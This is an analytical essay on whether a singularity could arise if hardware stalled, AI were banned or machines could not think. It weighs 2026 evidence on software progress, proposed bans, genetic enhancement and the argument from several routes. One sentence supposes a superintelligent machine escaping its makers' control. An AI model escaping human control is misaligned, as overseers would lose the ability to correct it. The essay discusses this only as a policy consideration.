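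Some software improvements also work better on larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If hardware stopped improving, researchers might never reach the scale at which the next such technique becomes useful. Davidson thinks scale dependence probably has little effect on the case for a software intelligence explosion, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time.

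Davidson and three co-authors modelled hardware and software research together in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). As Chan and colleagues summarize the result, fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. This result gives less support to an explosion after hardware progress has stopped, since software research alone would have to cause it.

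### Evidence from 2026

The most relevant evidence comes from experiments that hold computing power fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips of the same type. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes a year later, a fifteenfold gain without better hardware. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined 77 records to see which improvements came from people and which from AI agents, in an analysis listed in its *Notes*. The contest shows that software can improve a lot on the same hardware, though speeding up the training of a small model with a fixed target is easier than developing the next frontier model.

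Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model design 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, a little less than doubling each year. Adding more AI researchers might not sustain this pace, because much of the gain came from collecting and filtering text that people had written. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it is unclear how well this works in other fields.

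OpenAI's own figures show a much sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen data after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures for METR, reports that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of this loss, fell across 13 models by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

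This could be the start of a software explosion, but there are more ordinary explanations. A LessWrong commenter argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. On this account, part of the improvement came from larger training runs, which could not keep growing if the supply of chips stopped. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

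Pretraining loss also doesn't capture much of what software can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from the results of their attempts. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models like o3.

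METR also examined research inside Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says progress there had become about twice as fast, which METR attributes mostly to AI, while training compute had not started growing faster. This counts against the idea that extra research labour is nearly useless unless computing power also grows faster. But computing power at Anthropic was still growing, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it stopped. Davidson still finds it plausible that computing power would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot check much of the reasoning.

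A large software gain on existing chips is quite likely. The evidence for runaway improvement is much weaker, because nobody has observed fully automated research or kept a whole company's computing power fixed.

### Competition and bans

Vinge thought competition would defeat a ban on AI even if every government understood the danger and feared it. Hutter was less certain. He wrote that resisting technology and market forces is "very difficult (but not impossible)", and compared it to the slow political response to climate change. He also thought preventing faster computers would be harder than preventing AI research.

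The competition argument depends on rivals keeping the advantage they gain. Suppose a company would gain 10 billion dollars by breaking a ban, but inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it and the penalty is 30 billion. The expected penalty is 15 billion, which is more than the company would gain. The argument also depends on the winner benefiting. If everyone believed that a superintelligent machine would escape its makers' control, nobody would have a reason to build one first.

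Yudkowsky once told the science writer John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He made an exception for a ruler with magical powers or an "utterly unshakeable regime".

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for an international ban on building superhuman AI. Governments would supervise powerful AI chips, outlaw research into more efficient AI, and be willing to destroy a data centre that defied the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a reasonable limit on unsupervised chips may be as low as eight of the best from 2024. They also favour raising human intelligence so that more capable people can work out how to build AI safely. If the plan worked,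 it would delay thinking machines, which people with enhanced brains might eventually build.

Modern AI is easier to police than the ubiquitous computers Yudkowsky had in mind, because the largest training runs need huge data centres and very few factories can make their chips. The history of nuclear weapons is also somewhat encouraging. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today, although many other countries could build a bomb. But a germ laboratory is easier to hide than a uranium plant, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the 1972 treaty banning them.

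Software progress would make AI harder to police over time. If the computing needed for a given model halved every eight months, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to about 3 × 10²¹ after ten years. One chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could finish that in three months. Governments that permanently banned large training runs would therefore also have to restrict the research that makes small runs more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares include such research in their proposed ban for this reason. Research is much harder to monitor than a data centre, though efficiency would probably improve more slowly with fewer people working on it.

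Rival companies have begun to discuss limits on AI, which is surprising given Vinge's argument. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though they help competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that each company commit to stop at agreed levels until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. But Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by getting more out of reinforcement learning, or would use the delay to find better training methods. The proposals are voluntary so far, and they would slow development rather than end it.

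### What a ban on AI would leave legal

Recent proposals mostly concern machines. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress, but it has not become law. According to a November description in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. None of these measures would stop parents from selecting embryos or scientists from studying ways to edit human genes.

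A ban that defined superintelligence by ability alone could also cover biological superintelligence. A public statement organized by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it is safe. Read literally, this could include a superintelligent person, but the statement was about AI. Computers made of living neurons are harder to classify because they combine brain tissue with programs, and a broad definition of an AI system might cover them.

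Other laws, passed for reasons unrelated to a singularity, already restrict some biological methods. Many countries prohibit changes to the genes that children inherit, and in 2015 the United States Congress began barring its drug regulator from considering trials of embryos with such changes. If lawmakers came to see enhanced people as a way around the AI ban, they might pass stricter laws. Miller's argument about competition between countries would then apply to enhancing children as well as to building machines, though the benefits of enhancement would take decades to arrive.

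A ban that spared ordinary computers would also leave open a route that Vinge called intelligence amplification. In 1993 he thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested building programs that combine human intuition with machine calculation, and treating a group on a network as a single organism. He considered this an easier route to superhuman ability than AI, because people would start from minds that already work. Without thinking programs, however, people would still have to think at human speed. It would also become harder to say that their tools were not AI as the tools did more of the thinking.

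### When everything stops

No government is likely to ban all technical progress, but progress might run out. The biologist Gunther Stent predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a golden age of plenty. Vinge noted that Stent had named transhuman intelligence as one development that would upset Stent's forecast.

In the 1998 debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, would not bring a singularity without superintelligence. Vinge agreed because he expected tools and design problems to become too complex for people, and progress as a whole to level off. If he was right, designers' intelligence would be the limit, and anything that produced better designers could restart progress. A method of enhancing brains would do this as well as AI, provided people found it before they got stuck.

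A singularity after all technical progress had *permanently* stopped is close to a contradiction, because designing a better mind would itself end the halt. People could avoid the contradiction in two ways. They could use existing techniques on a larger scale, for example by training a bigger AI model with a known method. This might produce a superhuman mind, which would satisfy Vinge's definition, but that mind could not improve on the method without ending the halt. Or they could repeat a technique that raises intelligence a little each time, such as selective breeding, which farmers already know how to do. Breeding could in principle produce ever more intelligent generations without any new invention, but it would need centuries of control over who had children.

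### Natural selection, schooling and test scores

If nobody controlled reproduction, natural selection would still change human genes. It does not necessarily favor intelligence, and recent evidence suggests that it has been slightly reducing it. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) reports that, among about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, people with more of the gene variants associated with longer schooling had fewer children on average, and those variants became rarer. The paper estimates that the full genetic effect might lower average IQ by about 0.3 points a decade.

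That is a loss of about 0.75 points per 25-year generation, a tenth the size of the gain in the breeding example. Even if selection reversed and raised IQ at the same rate, the average would take more than 3,000 years to rise by 95 points, to about the level of the most intelligent person now alive. The direction can change because it depends on who has children in a particular society. Akbari and colleagues (2024) studied ancient DNA and found that variants now linked to higher test scores became more common in western Eurasia over the last ten thousand years. But those variants may have spread for other reasons, and their effects on people in the distant past are uncertain.

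Schooling works much faster. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points. Countries where many children leave school early could therefore make large gains with existing methods. But each child starts from the beginning, and no country can keep adding a year of school every generation forever.

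The Flynn effect, the long rise in test scores, shows how much changes in people's surroundings can raise scores. It has also stopped or reversed in several rich countries. Bratsberg and Rogeberg, in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose among men born up to about 1975 and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so changes in which families had more children could not explain it. In the United States, Dworak and colleagues (2023) compared online test results from nearly 400,000 adults between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell in three of four areas and rose in the fourth, mentally rotating shapes.

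These falls show that the earlier rise in scores was not self-sustaining, since people with higher scores did not automatically raise their children's scores further. The falls do not prove that people are becoming less intelligent, because scores also depend on which skills schools teach and how familiar people are with the tests. Some likely causes of the earlier rise, such as better nutrition and medicine, depended on technology, which improved throughout the twentieth century.

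Culture could also keep changing. People could make much better use of the intelligence they had if they organized research better, spread good teaching methods or stopped wasting talent because of poverty and prejudice. But a new way of thinking, such as statistics or a better mathematical notation, is a kind of technique. If progress in such techniques stopped too, very little would remain that could push intelligence far beyond the human range.

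### The completion conjecture

Bostrom has a more general reason to expect superhuman minds. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. If superhuman intelligence is such a capability, the conjecture implies that people will eventually achieve it, even if the first few methods fail.

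The conjecture doesn't apply if all technological progress stops, because it assumes that development continues. It applies much better if only hardware stops improving, since researchers can still work on software, brains and eventually other kinds of machine. Whether it applies under a ban on AI is less clear. Other research would continue, so the conjecture suggests that biologists would find another way to create superhuman minds. But if the ban covered every such method and lasted forever, development would effectively have stopped in the only relevant area.

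Even where it applies, the conjecture gives no date, and Bostrom was not certain of it. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. If enhancing brains beyond the human range were that difficult and there were no other route to a singularity, people could continue research for thousands of years without reaching one.

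## The argument from several independent routes

Someone who expects a singularity does not have to say how it will come about. If computers never think, geneticists might raise human intelligence, and if that fails, connecting brains to machines might work better. Every route would have to fail for there to be no singularity. This is the usual reason for thinking a singularity is likely even if computers never think, and it works only if the routes don't all fail for the same reason.

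### From Vinge to Bostrom

In a parenthesis introducing his four means in 1993, Vinge wrote that having several was "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur", but he didn't say how much confidence it added. In September 1998, he ranked the possible outcomes by probability, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked "No Singularity" second most likely, ahead of intelligence amplification and the global organism he called Metaman, because he thought people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

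The Singularity Institute's *What is the Singularity?* states the argument most plainly: "All it takes is one technology". It compares the first smarter-than-human mind to the first self-copying chemical, which gave rise to life. It also counts a single mind well beyond the human range as a singularity, whether or not a long series of improvements follows, so a route has to succeed only once.

Miller (2012), in *Singularity rising*, names self-improving AI, brain emulation, genetic manipulation and drugs as routes to a singularity. In a guest post on Libresco's blog, he wrote that the "many independent paths", together with huge economic and military incentives, made him confident of a singularity even if people ought to avoid one. He defines it as the time when enhanced intelligence radically remakes civilization, which a large number of brilliant people might do without any runaway process.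 According to Hanson, Miller also called the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 "robust". The number of routes cannot support a date, because the route that succeeds might take centuries. Speaking to the podcast host Razib Khan, Miller was also very bullish about Kurzweil's prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030, but that prediction concerns only one route.

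Nick Bostrom gave the fullest version of this argument in the second chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He discusses five routes to superintelligence: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks or organizations. He concludes that people can be more confident of eventually reaching superintelligence because there are several routes. An online reading group summarized the chapter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*.

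Bostrom considers some routes more promising than others. He thinks brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence, because implants carry serious health risks, the eyes and ears are already good at getting information into the brain, and the brain is probably limited in other ways. People also could not easily copy knowledge from one brain to another, since each brain represents concepts in its own way. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, biological enhancement might produce a weak form of superintelligence by itself and could also speed up work on AI and emulation.

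Most of Bostrom's routes to superintelligence end with a machine. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he argued that machines can ultimately process far more information than any enhanced brain, and that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He also assumed that science and technology keep advancing and that no catastrophe destroys humanity first. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect superintelligence even if any one approach to AI stalls, but a much weaker one if no machine can think.

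### What the argument assumes

With its premises written out, the argument is:

1. There are several distinct ways to create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Each has a fair chance of success.
3. The failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail.
4. Success by any of them would start a runaway and not merely produce cleverer people.
5. So a singularity is likely, even if some of the routes fail.

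It is easy to count the same route twice. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves itself. All four are kinds of AI research that run on computers, so they count as one route here, because losing every computer would block them all. Brain emulation and AI also overlap. Bostrom expects attempts at emulation to reveal enough about the brain for programmers to build AI on similar principles before anyone emulates a person accurately.

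The pathways in the DeepMind report show how routes can compensate for one another. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to look harder for new algorithms if larger models stop bringing gains. If individual AIs levelled off near human ability, large numbers of them working together might still far surpass it. Biology could also compensate for AI. If thinking machines proved impossible, investors might move some of their money into enhancing brains, which would make the biological route more likely to succeed. But the report lists obstacles that could slow several pathways at once, such as a shortage of chips and energy or a deliberate slowdown.

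One route can also hinder another. The blog post *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?* suggests that an early lead in AI might grow until genetic enhancement could no longer compete, and that highly intelligent people might refuse to build machines that would make them obsolete. Bostrom instead expects such people to speed up the arrival of those machines. If one successful route is enough, neither the AI lead nor the refusal matters much to the argument, but the refusal would matter if enhanced people were near their biological limits and needed machines to go further.

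The early versions mostly pass over the premise about a runaway. A contributor to *SRG 4* tested it by rewriting Good's argument for an "ultraintelligent person", who could far surpass everyone else at every intellectual activity, including improving people. Another reader replied that an ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computing machine. Surpassing one's own kind is not enough for a runaway, because designing a better mind may take abilities or resources that even the best of that kind lack.

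Brain emulation faces a similar difficulty. The first emulations might think like ordinary people, only faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. A fast human mind is more promising than a fast dog mind because people already do research on minds, but someone still has to discover how to make the next mind more intelligent.

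### Three routes at 50%

If there are *n* independent routes and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three routes at 50% each, this is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

Now suppose that all three routes need some condition that has a 60% chance of holding, such as the survival of an advanced industrial economy. If it holds, each route independently has a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds then falls to 0.6 × 0.875, or 52.5%. Ten such routes would raise it only to 59.9%, and no number could raise it above 60%.

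The shared condition reduces the total even if each route keeps its original 50% chance. A defender could object that the calculation above doesn't show this, because it also lowers each route's chance to 30% (60% of 50%). To keep each route at 50% overall, its chance when the condition holds must be five in six. The probability that at least one route succeeds is then 0.6 × (1 − (1/6)³), or 59.7%, compared with 87.5% without the shared condition.

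The argument is meant to reassure someone who has just learned that computers have failed. Suppose AI is one of the three routes. The table gives the chances before and after failures for the version in which each route has a 50% chance if the shared condition holds.

| What people know | Independent routes | Shared condition with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has failed yet | 87.5% | 52.5% |
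| AI has failed | 75% | 32% |
| AI and one other route have failed | 50% | 14% |

The right-hand column falls faster because each failure is also evidence that the condition does not hold. After AI fails, the chance that the condition holds drops from 60% to about 43%.

The cause of one route's failure determines how much can be inferred about the others. If thought relies on physics that no program can capture, AI would fail, but that would be no reason to expect enhanced brains to fail. If AIs reached human level and then stalled because every gain made the next one harder, people trying to improve brains should expect the same trouble. A catastrophe that destroyed all computers would not be evidence about whether intelligence can keep growing, but it might wreck the economy that most of the other routes need.

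### What the routes have in common

The next table lists Bostrom's five routes and molecular nanotechnology, which some participants in the 1998 debate counted as a sixth. It shows whether each route depends on digital computers, an advanced industrial economy, freedom to do research, and the proportionality thesis.

| Route | Digital computers | Industrial economy | Freedom to do research | Proportionality thesis |
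|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brain emulation | Yes, to map the brain and to run it | Yes | Yes | Yes, to get beyond faster human minds |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Yes | Yes | Yes, including trials on people | Yes |
| Networks and organizations | Helpful but not essential | Partly | Mostly freedom to organize | Yes |
| Genetic enhancement | For reading DNA, but not for breeding | For laboratory methods | Yes, except for breeding | Yes |
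| Molecular nanotechnology | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, and another route must supply the better minds |

Every route to a singularity in the core sense depends on the proportionality thesis. If gains in intelligence soon stop helping people or machines create more intelligence, the six routes might produce six kinds of superhuman mind, but even together they wouldn't produce runaway growth in intelligence. This problem doesn't affect the Singularity Institute's version of the singularity, which requires only one superhuman mind.

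The need for freedom to do research is less of a shared weakness than it looks, because governments pass different laws for different technologies. According to the same blog post, China also had fewer qualms than Western countries about research on genes and intelligence. A single law is therefore unlikely to close every route, though a worldwide fear of superhuman minds might lead governments to close several.

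The four suppositions about losing computers leave very different lists of routes to a singularity. The table covers only one kind of halt to progress, in which hardware stops improving.

| Route | Existing computers destroyed | Hardware stops improving | Permanent ban on AI | No computer can think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Only after rebuilding | Yes, through better software | No | No |
| Brain emulation | Only after rebuilding | If existing machines are powerful enough | Probably not | No |
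| Brain-computer interfaces | Only after rebuilding | Yes, within the limits of existing chips | Yes, with ordinary programs | Yes, with ordinary programs |
| Networks and organizations | Yes, but more slowly | Yes | Yes, if the members are people | Yes, if the members are people |
| Genetic enhancement | Breeding, and perhaps cloning | Yes | Yes, unless the law covers it | Yes |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Only after rebuilding | Doubtful, since it would be new hardware | Yes, with human designers | Yes, perhaps to build minds that are not digital |

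Only genetic enhancement and organizations remain in some form under all four. If every kind of progress stopped, genetic enhancement would be limited to selective breeding, and organizations would be limited to having more people work together by known methods.

Organizations are a doubtful second route. A commenter on *SRG 4* thought organizations probably could not become much more capable than they already are. Another answered that a team of people with better and better AI had no upper limit, and the first pointed out that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Without thinking machines, organizations can still improve, but they have never produced runaway growth in their members' intelligence.

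Brain-computer interfaces add little for the reasons Bostrom gives, and ordinary programs could supply memory and arithmetic but not better judgement. Nanotechnology might help people scan brains or build new kinds of device, but somebody would still have to work out what to build. If no computer can think, or if a ban on AI lasts, genetic enhancement is therefore the main route left, and a singularity is not much more likely than genetic enhancement leading to one by itself.

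### Hanson's complaint about lists

In September 1998 John Clark, a member of the Extropians list, told Hanson that AI was only one path to the singularity. Nanotechnology was another and quantum computers perhaps a third, and "you only need one path to go somewhere". Hanson answered that this was the basic problem with such discussions. Many people expected a big, fast change, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. The discussion soon turned into a list of possibilities, and nobody examined any one closely enough to make progress.

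Hanson had tried to prevent this by asking everyone to discuss only Vinge's idea. Vinge then replied with his own list of mechanisms, and Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

The arithmetic supports Hanson's worry. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. If each route's true chance is 1%, that figure falls to about 10%. Hardly anyone can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance for a technology that doesn't exist, so a long list of routes can turn small errors in judgement into a large error in the conclusion.

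Experts can differ by far more than that. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked participants which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among respondents at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose brain emulation, while none of the respondents from a group of the hundred most cited AI researchers did.

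The best reply is that a list can be good evidence when each item has its own support. A company that drills ten exploratory wells can reasonably expect to find oil without knowing which well will produce it, and showing that one well is dry would not refute that forecast. Similarly, a successful argument against thinking machines does not refute the case for genetic enhancement, so critics of the singularity have to answer the case for each.

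But the oil company can look up how often similar wells have succeeded, and it knows whether they all tap the same rock. Nobody has such a record for superhuman minds. Bostrom's chapter partly meets Hanson's demand because it examines the routes separately and largely dismisses one of them. To meet it fully, an advocate would have to estimate the chance that each remaining route leads to a runaway and identify which obstacles could stop several routes at once.
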